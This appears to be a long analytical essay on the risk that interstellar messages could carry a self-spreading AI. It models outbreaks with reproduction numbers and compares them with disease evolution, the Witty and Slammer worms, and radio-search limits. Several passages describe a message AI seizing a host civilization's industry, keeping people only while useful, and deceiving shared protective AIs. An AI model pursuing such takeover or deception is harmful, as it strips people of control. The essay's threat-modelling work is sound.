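At three-quarters of light speed, the chance is 50 percent. This agrees with the simulations, in which at about that speed observers become more likely to see no settled regions than to see some.

The evidence for fast expansion depends on our ability to notice settled regions. Hanson and colleagues admit that if these regions look only subtly different from unsettled ones, current data can't constrain the speed at all. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts Hanson and colleagues' limits on how common expansionists are but argues that machines could spread inconspicuously. Barnett's worry holds only if something like this is true.

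### How fast ships could go

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) makes the best-known case for fast travel. It argues that one civilization could send probes to every galaxy within reach. The civilization would dismantle Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors. These would power fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnetic fields. Each probe would carry a 30-gram self-copying machine.

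Because the launchers supply the speed, the probes need fuel only to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on 50 percent of light speed for probes that brake with nuclear fission, 80 percent for fusion and 99 percent for antimatter. They also allow 99 percent for probes with no braking rocket, which would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them before they reached very distant galaxies. Barnett attributes the 99 percent figure to coilguns and the 80 percent figure to fusion rockets, but the same launchers would accelerate all the probes, and the speeds differ because of how the probes brake. A fusion probe needs a mass of about 14 tons to stop 30 grams from 80 percent of light speed, and would need more than a billion tons to stop the same 30 grams from 99 percent.

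They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, so they plan 40 launches for each galaxy to get one probe through. They warn that ten times as many large grains would make it problematic to reach anything beyond the Local Group, the small cluster that contains the Milky Way, but this seems too pessimistic. In their formula, the number of probes needed rises exponentially with both distance and dust. At that dust density, the farthest galaxies would need hundreds of trillions of probes each, but a galaxy 100 million light-years away would need fewer than two on average.

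The rocket figures are harder to believe, because the 30 grams that arrive must include whatever is left of the engine. A 500-ton machine is a safer assumption. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching fusion probes of that size to every reachable galaxy would take 11,400 years of a Sun-like star's energy output instead of six hours. The larger probes would launch later but still travel at 80 percent of light speed.

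Coasting probes also fall further behind signals as space expands. A probe launched today at 99 percent of light speed could never get beyond galaxies that are now about 13 billion light-years away, while a signal could reach galaxies now about 15.5 billion light-years away. In the long run, probes would miss about 36 percent of the region that signals can reach, compared with 3 percent if space were not expanding. A civilization could avoid most of this shortfall by having its probes stop along the way and launch new ones.

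Barnett quotes Paul Christiano, who doubted that we understand physics and cosmology well enough to be 90 percent confident that settlement would spread faster than 0.9 times the speed of light. But Christiano also conceded that he had been too pessimistic about fast travel, and that travel was "pretty unlikely" to be slow enough for the question to matter. The quotation therefore supports treating slow settlement as possible but unlikely.

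Turchin attributes the strongest form of the objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an alien superintelligence would spread at practically the speed of light and would have no reason to send a SETI-attack. Turchin rejects this argument because it would make every kind of SETI useless. That implication is correct, but it doesn't refute the argument, since listening could be both useless and safe. His better answer is that nobody knows the limits of intelligence or engineering, so slower travel deserves some probability.

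### Why most civilizations would have to die young

A signal's head start over ships matters only if somebody is at the naive stage when the signal passes. In Turchin's example, the senders are in the Andromeda galaxy, which he places 2 million light-years away, and their ships travel at half the speed of light. He gives their signal a head start of 1 million years. If the signal comes at a random time in Earth's history of about 5 billion years, the odds that our naive stage falls within the head start are 1 in 5,000. But the signal would take 2 million years to arrive and the ships 4 million, so the head start is actually 2 million years and the odds are 1 in 2,500.

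The senders could expect even one victim in the Milky Way only if a new civilization arose here about every 2 million years. At that rate, thousands would have come before us. If a few of those had survived and built powerful AI, the nearest sender would be in our galaxy, close enough to travel here. So nearly all of them must have died out or fallen silent first. This is why Turchin's argument requires that most naive civilizations die out before they can become senders.

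Very slow ships loosen the condition but don't remove it. If ships travel at a hundredth of light speed, a signal from Andromeda arrives about 200 million years before they do. Turchin puts the chance of success at 40 percent if the Milky Way produces one civilization every 500 million years. Around ten earlier civilizations would still have to be silent.

In the draft, he guesses that perhaps one civilization in a thousand survives to become a sender. In the expansionist model, the proportion that expands must be far lower. If civilizations expand at half the speed of light, Hanson and colleagues' figures imply that there must be more than a thousand that never expand for each one that does before we should expect even one predecessor in our galaxy. For 2,500 predecessors, the ratio would be about 3 million to one.

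Turchin also calculates the minimum distance to victims at which an attack is worthwhile. By his figures, it is 15 times as great for a civilization that travels at 0.9 of light speed as for one that doesn't travel at all. A direct count shows that the distance at which the senders can expect their first victim grows by a factor of only 1.4, because the number of naive civilizations that appear in the shell within *T* years is proportional to (1 − (*v*/*c*)³)*T*⁴. Fast ships make the attack less effective mainly by making victims rarer within a given distance.

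If AI is easy to build, civilizations pass through the naive stage quickly and few signals reach them during it. If it is very hard, almost all civilizations die out before building one, and there may be no senders. Turchin concludes that building AI must be moderately difficult.

Turchin had earlier estimated the risk at about 1 percent, but he lowered his estimate because many civilizations would have to fail and at least one would have to succeed. In 2018 he called the risk "minor".

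### From one galaxy to another

Turchin describes two situations that would favour an attack. In one, nobody can travel between stars and AI never becomes superintelligent, so many long-lived civilizations share a galaxy and try to influence one another by radio. He compares this to an internet with viruses. The absence of alien visitors wouldn't mean that these civilizations had died out, since none of them could reach us.

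In the other scenario, civilizations have strong AI and ships that travel at 0.1 to 0.5 of light speed, but they are about 100 million light-years apart. Each sender fills its own galaxy with probes and uses messages to reach the next one. Turchin argues that messages should do better than ships between galaxies because there is less dust to hinder signals than inside a galaxy, the long empty distances are hard on ships, and the accelerating expansion of the universe raises the energy needed for travel. The claim about empty distances is doubtful, since Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a longer trip mostly means a longer wait, and empty space contains less dust for ships to hit.

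His remaining reason, that senders can aim at a whole galaxy, is much better. From 100 million light-years away, a dish 30 or 40 metres wide, transmitting at a wavelength of 3 centimetres, could cover the whole Milky Way with one beam. Every star in it would receive a signal as strong as one from an all-sky beacon of the same power 25,000 light-years away. Senders twice as far away would need no more power if they narrowed the beam to fit the galaxy.

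Turchin also suggests turning a galaxy into a picture by building Dyson spheres around a billion of its stars, which would then appear as dark dots. He thinks the picture could carry about a gigabyte across billions of light-years. At one bit per star it would carry only 125 megabytes, though that might still be enough for a small seed AI.

### Barnett's one or two in a thousand

Barnett bases his estimate of the risk from SETI on two guesses. He gives a 99 percent chance that at least one of the counterarguments is right and the danger is minimal. The main counterarguments are that ships travel almost as fast as signals, that we would see any expansionists close enough to reach us, and that senders who really wanted our attention would have got it by now. If every counterargument fails, he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that SETI directly causes human extinction within the next 1,000 years.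 Multiplying that by the 1 percent chance that they all fail gives a risk of 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

He calls the estimate "highly non-robust", and neither input comes from a calculation. The three counterarguments are also not independent. Hanson and colleagues infer high speeds from the empty sky, so if settled regions are hard to see, the argument from visibility fails and much of the evidence for speed is lost too. If the counterarguments were independent and each had a 78 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are wrong would be about 1 percent. If that chance were instead 5 percent, the risk would be 0.5 to 1 percent.

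The second guess may be too high. It covers a thousand years, though we may be naive for only a few more decades, and it has to account for every obstacle to decoding and running the program. It also leaves out Turchin's condition that most civilizations die young. One critic, who doubted that a program could survive transmission and translation, put the plausibility of the danger at trillionths of a percent. That is about a hundred-billionth of Barnett's figure, and no observation so far can show which is closer to the truth.

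## Whether infection would destroy civilizations in contact

Barnett's estimate concerns the danger to a single listener. Whether a message could destroy many civilizations depends on its reproduction number, R.

### A model of an outbreak

The following model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured any of its inputs. For one host,

*R* = *N* × *d* × *a*.

Here *N* is the number of civilizations that become able to receive the signal while the host transmits, *d* is the chance that each of them detects and decodes it, and *a* is the chance that a civilization that decodes the message acts on it and becomes a host. If new civilizations appear at a steady rate, *N* is that rate multiplied by the transmitter's lifetime. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (Balbi and Ćirković, 2021) uses the same product to count the technosignatures, or detectable signs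 of technology, that exist at any one time.

Suppose that one new civilization appears within range every 10,000 years and that a host transmits for a million years. Its signal then reaches about 100 new civilizations. If a tenth of them decode the message and a twentieth of those act on it, 0.5 percent become hosts and R is 0.5. The outbreak dies out after producing an average of two hosts, including the first. If half of those that decode the message act on it, 5 percent become hosts and R is 5. The outbreak then grows unless it dies out early by chance, which has a probability of less than 1 percent.

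A host that collapses after a century reaches only 0.01 newcomers on average, so its R is close to zero no matter how persuasive the message is.

| How long a host transmits | Newcomers exposed | R if 0.5% succumb | R if 5% succumb | Share that must succumb for R to reach one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | impossible |
| 10,000 years | 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 100,000 years | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10% |
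| 1 million years | 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 1% |
| 10 million years | 1,000 | 5 | 50 | 0.1% |

The payload can therefore kill the people who built the transmitter, and their successors too, as long as it leaves a transmitter that works.

The table leaves out civilizations that are already listening when the signal first arrives. If the naive stage lasts 30 years, including them raises the century-long host's audience from 0.01 to 0.013 and makes no noticeable difference to the others. Nearly every victim of a long-lived host builds its first radio telescopes after the signal has begun arriving. In *Monte Carlo estimation of the probability of causal contacts between communicating civilisations*, Lares, Funes and Gramajo (2020) simulated a galaxy of civilizations that appear, send and receive signals, and vanish. They similarly found that a civilization was most likely to make contact at the moment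 it acquired the technology.

Even in the growing outbreak, where R is 5, 95 of the 100 newcomers come to no harm. By contrast, in the standard model of a disease that leaves survivors immune, an R of 5 means that more than 99 percent of people eventually catch it, because they keep meeting infected people. A civilization is vulnerable for only a few decades, and the 5 percent is its chance of succumbing during all of that time. A message would destroy most of the civilizations that hear it only if that chance were above 50 percent, which is a much stronger condition than R above one.

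The outbreak in the example is also slow. With one newcomer every 10,000 years and one in 20 becoming infected, a host waits 200,000 years on average to infect another civilization. If its signal carries 1,000 light-years, the infection advances at well under 1 percent of the speed of light. Turchin expects an attack to move at almost the speed of light, but that requires many more listeners within range. A signal that carried 10,000 light-years would reach roughly 100 times as many, because the Galaxy is a flat disc on that scale, and the wait would fall to about 2,000 years, less than the signal's typical travel time.

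Later hosts would also infect fewer others than the first did, because their audiences overlap. If listeners are spread evenly in all directions, a new host within range of an old one shares, on average, 47 percent of the old host's audience. Growth therefore comes mainly from the edge of the infected region, and the number of hosts can't keep doubling for the 50 replication cycles that Turchin allows.

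### How long a transmitter could last

No message could spread in this model if transmitters typically lasted only as long as humans have used radio, which is little more than a century. But Balbi and Ćirković argue that a technosignature's lifetime has almost nothing to do with the age of the civilization that made it. Relatively short-lived cultures built some of the most durable structures on Earth, such as the walls of Cuzco.

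Balbi and Ćirković simulated a million technosignatures within 1,000 light-years of Earth, with every order of magnitude of lifetime equally likely, up to a billion years. The overwhelming majority of those whose signals would be arriving now were long-lived. The same selection would favour long-lived hosts. If transmitters' lifetimes are distributed this way between one year and a billion years, only a ninth of transmitters last more than 100 million years, but they account for 90 percent of all transmitting time and therefore 90 percent of the chances to infect a newcomer.

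Equal likelihood is a generous assumption. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) points out that a radio transmitter uses energy at least in proportion to its lifetime, so long-lived ones should be rarer. If transmitters that last ten times as long are ten times as rare, each order of magnitude of lifetime contributes equally to the total. Long-lived transmitters would still do nearly all the spreading, because in the example a host that lasts less than 10,000 years can't replace itself even if every listener becomes infected.

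Unlike a wall, a transmitter needs power and repairs to last. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) argues that automation and artificial intelligence could keep machines working long after their makers have gone. That is plausible for an AI that can mine materials and make its own spare parts. It is much less plausible for a transmitter built from a blueprint and left unattended, since humans have never built a machine that maintained itself for even a century. A message that carries a capable AI therefore has another advantage over one that carries a blueprint or a creed.

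### Why diseases don't always become mild

Biologists once expected every parasite to become harmless in time, because a parasite that kills its hosts destroys the only resource it has. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* recounts how they abandoned this "avirulence hypothesis" after finding situations in which harming the host helps a parasite. The reason is visible in the usual formula for a disease's reproduction number in a population with no immunity, which *The adaptive evolution of virulence* gives as

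*R*₀ = *βS* / (*μ* + *ν* + *γ*).

R₀ is the rate at which an infected host infects others, divided by the rate at which infections end. The first rate is the transmission rate, *β*, multiplied by the density of susceptible hosts, *S*. The second is the sum of the rates at which infected hosts die of other causes (*μ*), die of the disease (*ν*) and recover (*γ*). Killing hosts faster shortens the infection and lowers R₀. But a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host often spreads more easily too, which raises *β*.

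Suppose a mild strain infects one person every five days for 20 days, so its R₀ is 4. A harsher strain infects people twice as fast. If it kills or disables its hosts after eight days, its R₀ is 3.2 and the mild strain outcompetes it. If its hosts last 15 days, its R₀ is 6 and it outcompetes the mild strain. Visher, Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, explain that the result depends on how transmission increases with harm. If transmission keeps rising in proportion to harm, parasites evolve to be as harmful as possible. If each increase in harm adds less transmission than the last, they evolve to an intermediate level of harm.

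The best-known example is the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control its rabbits. Gupta (2024), in *Darwin review*, describes how the virus was extremely deadly at first and became milder over the years, but stopped at an intermediate level. Laboratory studies showed that it could have become milder still, and it probably didn't because the sores it causes help it spread between rabbits. The rabbits meanwhile evolved resistance, and according to Visher and colleagues the virus then began to grow more harmful again.

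### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

In the interstellar model, an infection lasts as long as its transmitter, so the death of the host's people reduces the message's spread only if it happens while the transmitter still needs them. If half of all infected civilizations collapsed before finishing a transmitter, R would halve. An AI whose goal was to spread would therefore have this reason to keep people alive and cooperative only as long as it depended on their factories.

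Some parasites on Earth are in a similar position. Silva and Koella (2025), in *Virulence Evolution*, describe "obligate killers", which can leave a host only when it dies, and the "Curse of the Pharaoh" hypothesis, which predicts that parasites with long-lived stages outside the host can be deadlier. The evidence is mixed. A meta-analysis they cite found that fungi and bacteria that survive longer outside their hosts tend to be more harmful, but viruses that do so tend to be less harmful. *Variation in bacterial pathotype is consistent with the sit-and-wait hypothesis* notes, as a reason for doubt, that a parasite may have to divide its energy between exploiting its host and surviving outside it.

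Silva and Koella found such a trade-off in their own experiment. They stored spores from different lines of a microsporidian, a single-celled parasite, for up to 90 days and then used them to infect mosquitoes. During storage, the lines that had been most harmful to their previous hosts lost more of their ability to infect new ones. A similar trade-off might apply to messages, since a program designed to seize a civilization quickly may not be the best one for running a transmitter for a million years. But evolution can only make small changes to an existing parasite, while an intelligent designer could use separate parts of the program for taking over the civilization and maintaining the transmitter.

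Because signals can't travel faster than light, a host can also infect a civilization it never learns about. In an example from Lares and colleagues, two civilizations are 100 light-years apart, each lasts 50 years, and one appears 80 years after the other. The later one receives the earlier one's signals for 30 years, although the senders died out before it existed. Even if it survives, a host 1,000 light-years from its victim waits 2,000 years for the first sign that its message has worked, so it can't quickly correct a message that fails.

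Two processes that limit the damage from disease in nature are missing between civilizations. Rabbits became resistant to myxoma because each generation descended from the survivors of the last, but newly evolved civilizations don't descend from earlier ones, so they inherit no resistance. Killing rabbits also leaves fewer to breed, whereas killing one civilization doesn't affect how often others evolve elsewhere, unless its machines also take over the planets where new life might arise.

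Diseases do offer a reason to expect trouble for the first copies of a message. Visher and colleagues report that viruses from animals distantly related to us, especially bats, tend to be deadlier in humans but worse at spreading between us. These viruses have adapted to a different body. Similarly, a program that its senders had tested only on themselves might wreck a foreign civilization's economy by mistake and never gain control of the transmitter it needs to spread.

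### A worm that destroyed its hosts

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, can spread rapidly while carrying a harmful payload. One example, the Witty worm, appeared on 19 March 2004. CAIDA, an internet research group at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, tracked it by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses, where almost any traffic was suspicious.

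An infected machine sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random addresses, overwrote a random 65-kilobyte section of its own hard disk, and repeated the cycle until it crashed. Within 45 minutes, the worm had infected most of the about 12,000 vulnerable computers on the internet. After 12 hours, half of the infected machines were inactive, partly because of the damage and partly because their owners had blocked the worm or repaired the flaw.

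The destruction didn't stop the spread because it was slow compared with the search for new victims. With 12,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses, one random copy in 358,000 would hit a target. An infected machine needed about 18 cycles to find its first victim, during which it overwrote little more than a megabyte of its disk. At the average sending speed CAIDA measured, this took 17 minutes. A machine that ran for 12 hours could have infected about 40 others if uninfected targets had stayed as plentiful as at the start. A worm that erased the whole disk at once would have had an R of nearly zero.

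A security firm quoted in eWeek's *Fast-Moving Worm Crashes Computers* predicted that the Witty worm would eventually destroy the affected systems and cease to exist itself. Witty had a fixed number of computers to infect and could not survive without them. A self-maintaining transmitter, however, could keep sending its message after the infected civilizations were gone, until new ones appeared to receive it.

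### What could happen to a host

The worst outcome for the host is extinction with nothing left running, which also ends the infection there. This is most likely when the payload is a badly adapted program or a dangerous blueprint. If the host's members build an automatic transmitter before they die, it can keep infecting other civilizations until it breaks down with nobody left to repair it.

The message spreads more if machines replace the host civilization. The AI takes over the host's industry, the people die or lose all influence, and the machines maintain the transmitter. This is Turchin's main scenario, and it allows the long lifetimes in the lower rows of the table.

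A host civilization might instead survive but be exploited for a long time, with its people working for the transmitter because an AI forces them to or a creed persuades them. David Brin's novel *Existence* describes a version of this, according to Patheos' *Review of Existence by David Brin*. Small alien stones carry virtual copies of individuals from many worlds, along with instructions for building more stones. Their message convinces finders that no civilization survives for long, so the best anyone can do is put representatives of their own species into new stones. The stones tend to consume the civilizations that accept this argument. The stones are physical objects, but a signal could carry the same argument.

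Belief is a weak basis for a transmitter that has to run for a million years. Balbi and Ćirković note that people today could build larger pyramids than the ancient Egyptians did, but have no motive to. A creed would have to survive every reformation, war and change of fashion among its believers. If the creed lasted only 10,000 years, R would reach one only if every newcomer converted.

A message and its hosts could also both benefit. The message might provide cures and knowledge, take a modest share of its hosts' energy for retransmission, and leave them otherwise free. Its main disadvantage is a weaker signal. If it is sent with a tenth of the power of a ruthless rival, its signal carries 32 percent as far and covers 3 percent of the volume, so an R of 5 would fall to 0.16. To compensate, it would need to persuade about 30 times as large a share of its listeners or be transmitted for about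 30 times as long. The larger share is impossible if the ruthless message already persuades one listener in 20, but a contented host might keep its transmitter running for longer than a conquered one.

Competition between the two would not necessarily favour the gentler message. Gupta explains that when infection with one strain of a disease protects fully against the others, the strain with the highest R₀ eventually displaces the rest, whether or not it is the mildest. Messages would probably compete this way, because an AI that had taken over a civilization would be unlikely to run a rival's program.

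The remaining outcome is immunity, in which a civilization receives the message and doesn't become a host. It may fail to decode the message, decide not to run it, or have an AI of its own that recognises the trap. In the example with an R of 5, this happens to 19 listeners in 20. A related model suggests that an aggressor doesn't have to wipe out its victims. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) studied probes that mutate into predators and prey, and found many stable solutions in which large numbers of prey survive.

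### What would stop an outbreak

An outbreak shrinks once *R* falls below one, so a defence can stop it without protecting every civilization. At an *R* of 5, the defence has to protect more than four out of every five civilizations that would otherwise become hosts. At an *R* of 50, it has to protect more than 49 out of 50. The general threshold is 1 − 1/*R*. Gupta says a disease settles into a steady state when this same share of the population is immune.

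*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* argues that no filter can guarantee a civilization's safety. But if every listener used a filter that caught 90 percent of dangerous messages, an R of 5 would fall to 0.5. The message would then die out, though it would still destroy the occasional civilization first.

Differences between hosts have a similar effect. If a message works on only one kind of civilization in ten, its R is a tenth of what it would be if it worked on all of them. The senders could include programs for several kinds of host, but that makes the message longer. Turchin, however, describes the alien AI as a polymorphic virus, one that changes its form, and thinks it could learn about each host after it starts running. If so, variety protects only the civilizations that never run it, because they can't decode the message or don't want what it offers.

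Civilizations with strong AI of their own are no longer potential hosts, and they could warn others. A warning sent after the attack is discovered can't overtake the first wave of the signal, but in the example, almost all the victims appear long after that wave has passed. A warning that started 1,000 years late would still be in time for 99.9 percent of the civilizations that appear during a million-year transmission.

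A warning can also be much shorter than a program. Busch and Reddick's test message was less than a millionth as long as the largest program that receivers could collect in 30 years at Turchin's rate. Over the same distance and listening time, a warning of that length would need less than a millionth of the host's power. Turchin estimates that a healthy civilization already uses about a ten-millionth as much power as a host for its signals, so it would have to increase its signaling power about eightfold to send the warning.

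The harder problem is getting strangers to understand and believe the warning. Pictures of a planet before and after an attack might help. Somebody would also have to keep sending the warning for as long as the host kept transmitting.

### Contact that makes an outbreak worse

Civilizations that are strangers to each other have some protection because they are hard to reach, but regular contact removes much of it. Suppose a friendly network teaches newcomers a common language and a standard computer, so that all of them can decode a message instead of a tenth. In the example, R rises from 5 to 50. Civilizations that also trust messages from the network are more likely to act on them.

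The danger would be greatest among colonies of one civilization that constantly exchange programs. If there are 1,000 colonies with the same computers, all already listening, a host doesn't have to wait for new civilizations to evolve. If a tenth of the colonies succumb, the first host infects about 100 others, even if it collapses within a century, because its signals keep travelling after it has gone. A payload that kills its host quickly can therefore spread almost as well as one that leaves a durable transmitter. Visher and colleagues report laboratory evidence for a similar effect, in which abundant susceptible hosts at the start of an epidemic favour more harmful strains.

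Computer viruses are possible between colonies, although Leech's odds rule them out between strangers. An attacker in one colony would know exactly which processors and programs the others used.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 shows how quickly an infection can spread through systems with the same flaw. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its course. The worm was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. Microsoft had released a repair six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. Network operators began blocking the worm within an hour, but by then it had infected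 almost every vulnerable machine.

Infection would spread more slowly between colonies light-years apart, but they would not necessarily get more warning, because a repair travels no faster than an attack. If a colony turned hostile on the day somebody discovered a flaw, and its neighbours sent out the repair a day later, the attack could reach many of the other colonies first.

Identical systems also tend to fail together. If 1,000 varied colonies each have an independent 10 percent chance of succumbing to a message, about 900 survive. If the colonies are identical, there may instead be a 90 percent chance that all of them survive and a 10 percent chance that none do.

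A shared defence can have the same weakness. The Witty worm entered through a flaw in security products, so every computer it infected was running software meant to protect it. The worm appeared one day after the flaw was publicly announced, which left owners very little time to react. If many civilizations relied on copies of the same protective AI, a message that could deceive one copy could deceive them all.

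In a conversation that George Dyson recounts for Edge, Edward Teller said that any interstellar communication must be taking place in globular clusters, because civilizations there could get together more easily. These clusters are dense balls of stars, so signals would take less time to reach a neighbour and need less power. An outbreak would be most dangerous there, because a message could spread through connected civilizations far faster than through the rest of the Galaxy. It could then run out of new hosts in the cluster.

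Some experiments suggest that divided populations are safer. Visher and colleagues cite work on viruses of bacteria and moths in which host populations that kept infections mostly local favoured less transmissible strains, which used up their hosts more slowly. Distance might divide colonies somewhat in the same way, without anyone planning it. A colony 50 light-years from home would receive every software update 50 years late, so it would have good reason to write its own.

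## Whether such messages would explain a silent sky

Suppose that one civilization, long ago, started a message that takes over nearly everyone who hears it. Each new species builds radio telescopes, finds the message, runs it and loses control of its planet within a few decades, before it can settle other stars. That would answer Hart's objection, because one civilization's choice would determine the fate of the rest. *The 'Great Silence'*, a 1983 paper by *Existence* author David Brin, catalogued the proposed answers to the paradox. According to a set of lecture notes on the paper, it assumed that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. A self-replicating message would be such a mechanism, but it would also turn every civilization it took over into a transmitter.

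### Hosts should be loud

Turchin wrote about the danger of these messages, not the Fermi paradox, and his own argument makes them a poor answer to the paradox. He admits that the selection he describes should have filled the sky with signals that we don't see.

The outbreak model gives a rough estimate of how many hosts we should hear. Its *R* is the rate at which new hosts appear within range of an existing one, multiplied by how long a host transmits. Once the outbreak has reached everywhere, new hosts appear within range of Earth at the same rate and transmit for the same time, so the average number of hosts whose signals are reaching Earth is also *R*. The chance that no signal is arriving falls as the message spreads better, from 33 percent when *R* is 1.1 to 14 percent at 2 and 0.7 percent at 5.

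If hosts transmit in all directions, the message should reach us no later than any silence it causes, so a delay in the signals' arrival does not help explain the silence. When a host infects another civilization and the victim falls silent, we can notice only after the message has travelled from the host to the victim and the news of the silence has travelled from the victim to us. A signal that left the host for Earth at the same moment as the message to the victim would have a shorter path, or at worst an equal one.

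Some stories that answer the Fermi paradox with a harmful message still have detectable signals. In Charles Stross's "MAXO Signals", published in *Nature* in 2005, astronomers receive signals that turn out to resemble advance-fee scam e-mails. In John Barnes's "Enrico Fermi and the Dead Cat", as a reader of Schneier's blog recalled it, the organism that has eaten its makers keeps transmitting. Both stories could explain why nobody is left to talk to, but not why the sky is silent.

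### What the searches have excluded

Radio astronomers usually state their limits as the power a transmitter would need if it radiated equally in every direction. For a narrow beam, this figure is far higher than the power actually transmitted. The Arecibo radar reached about 10^13 watts by this measure. A civilization that used energy on the scale of its whole planet would have 10^16 to 10^17 watts available.

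Most searches look for steady, narrow tones, which nature doesn't produce. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (Mason, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) reanalyses a Breakthrough Listen survey of 1,327 nearby stars, using a model of the Galaxy to count the more distant stars in the same fields of view. *The FAST-SETI Milky Way Globular Cluster Survey I* (2025) reports a search of five globular clusters, the kind of place where Edward Teller expected civilizations to talk to one another. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) covers the sky at low frequencies, but with much less sensitivity.

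Efficiently coded data looks like noise and may fill a wide band, so a search for narrow tones would probably miss it. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, therefore measured the total radio power from each star between 2 and 4 gigahertz, whatever form the signal took.

| Search | Where it looked | Weakest transmitter it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
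| Mason and colleagues | 6.2 million modelled stars in 1,229 small fields | 5 × 10^16 watts within 8,000 light-years | At most 1 system in 100,000 has one |
| FAST | Five clusters 13,000 to 21,000 light-years away | 0.7 to 1.8 × 10^16 watts | None among several hundred thousand stars |
| Croft, apparently single stars hotter than red dwarfs | Within 326 light-years | 2 × 10^18 watts | Fewer than 1 star in 6,700 has one |
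| Croft, nearly all stars | Within 326 light-years | 2.2 × 10^19 watts | Fewer than 1 star in 43,000 has one |
| OVRO-LWA | The whole visible sky | 1.2 × 10^14 watts at 33 light-years, 1.2 × 10^18 at 3,260 | Limits on power only |

None of these searches found a transmitter. Croft matched 51 radio sources to stars, and 50 were known natural emitters. The other appears beside a red dwarf and is probably a background object. The method can't settle every case, because red dwarfs flare. One red dwarf, G 133-48, emits a steady radio signal that probably comes from its magnetic field, but the measured power doesn't rule out a transmitter.

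These limits still allow a great many hosts. If the message had taken over all ten million civilizations in Turchin's example, there would be one host for every 20,000 to 40,000 stars in the Galaxy. The limit from Mason and colleagues rules that out if the hosts send steady tones between 1.1 and 3.45 gigahertz, but it doesn't rule out a million hosts. The threshold may also be too optimistic. Croft raises the original survey's limits by a factor of 3.3 to correct for how its software measured signal strength, and the same correction would raise this threshold to about 1.7 × 10^17 watts.

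Much more powerful hosts would be hard to miss. If a host broadcast a tenth of the Sun's output in all directions as a narrow tone, the Breakthrough Listen survey could have detected it from more than 100 million light-years away, even after the correction. That survey covered only a tiny part of the sky, but the OVRO-LWA array could have detected the same host from about 18 million light-years away if it was transmitting at low frequencies at the time. Turchin's hosts take solar systems apart to build transmitters. If they broadcast in every direction at the frequencies astronomers have searched, there are probably none in our Galaxy. Hosts with the power of a single planet could still be common.

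Several suggestions would explain how hosts could exist without our hearing them. Each must also explain why the signal hasn't reached us but did reach the civilizations it is supposed to have destroyed.

### Transmitters that have stopped

The sky may be silent because the outbreak is over and the transmitters have failed. The hosts would have to have lasted long enough to infect others, then all stopped without being replaced. They would also have to have stopped early enough for their last signals to have already passed Earth. If a host 50,000 light-years away shut down 10,000 years ago, its signals will keep reaching Earth for another 40,000 years.

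This leaves the later civilizations unexplained. If one appears within range every 10,000 years and the last host stopped transmitting a million years ago, about 100 have since developed with no message to stop them. A wave of settlers might have prevented that. Brin, in *Xenology*, imagines colonists who overpopulate and ruin one world after another, leaving "wastelands empty of intelligence". He supposes that a ruined planet needs some 65 million years, about the time since the dinosaurs died out, to produce another intelligent species, and he even wonders whether such colonists killed the dinosaurs. He places that idea near the bottom of his list. A message has no effect on planets where nobody has built a radio, so new intelligent species would keep appearing there unless the hosts' machines travelled too.

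More radio silence can't test this version, because silence is what it predicts, but a search for ruins could. A careful survey of old planetary systems that found no derelict machines and no dismantled planets would count against it. So would contact with a civilization that had never heard the message, if it was old enough to have been listening during the outbreak.

### Beams that miss Earth

A host could save power by aiming narrow beams at planets that look habitable. The beam from a dish the size of Arecibo's, transmitting at a wavelength of 3 centimetres, covers less than a billionth of the sky, so a bystander would almost never be in the beam.

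Earth is a likely target for such messages. It has had life for billions of years, and for hundreds of millions its air has held plenty of oxygen, which a host civilization with good telescopes could detect from far away. If the beams carrying the message miss one suitable planet in ten, it is only mildly surprising that we have heard nothing, but a tenth of all civilizations escape. If they miss one in a million, the message might account for nearly all the missing civilizations, but it would be very unlikely to have missed us.

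Intermittent beams avoid part of this problem. A host with one beam and 10,000 targets could give each of them 53 minutes a year. Astronomers who looked at that host for a few minutes at a random time would have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching the beam, while a civilization that watched constantly would find it within a year. But at Turchin's 100 bits a second, 53 minutes is only enough to send 40 kilobytes, so the host would need a far faster link. Existing searches place some limits on intermittent signals. For the most powerful transmitters, Croft finds that fewer than 1 star in 26,000 has one that is always on and fewer than 1 in 8,000 has one that is on a tenth of the time. These searches would almost certainly have missed a beam that is on for 53 minutes a year.

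Croft also cites the astronomer Ben Zuckerman, who argues that a nearby civilization seeking contact would continuously aim powerful beams at a few hundred Earth-like planets. If hosts did that, they would be easy to find.

Watching the most likely stars without a break for several years would test the idea of intermittent beams. Astronomers could also search for waste heat, because a host that used much of its star's energy would glow in the infrared in every direction, even if its beam missed Earth. If they could show that no nearby stars glow this way, that would be evidence against such hosts.

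### Messages that only an advanced receiver can find

Matthew Barnett suggests that senders might hide the message from civilizations that cannot yet run it. He gives the example of 1932, when the engineer Karl Jansky was studying the first radio waves anyone had received from space. If a message had been among them, people would have had decades to examine it before they had a computer that could run it, and they might have worked out its purpose and agreed to leave it alone. People who found one today could put it on the internet within days and run it soon afterwards. Barnett admits that this suggestion may look like an attempt to avoid falsification.

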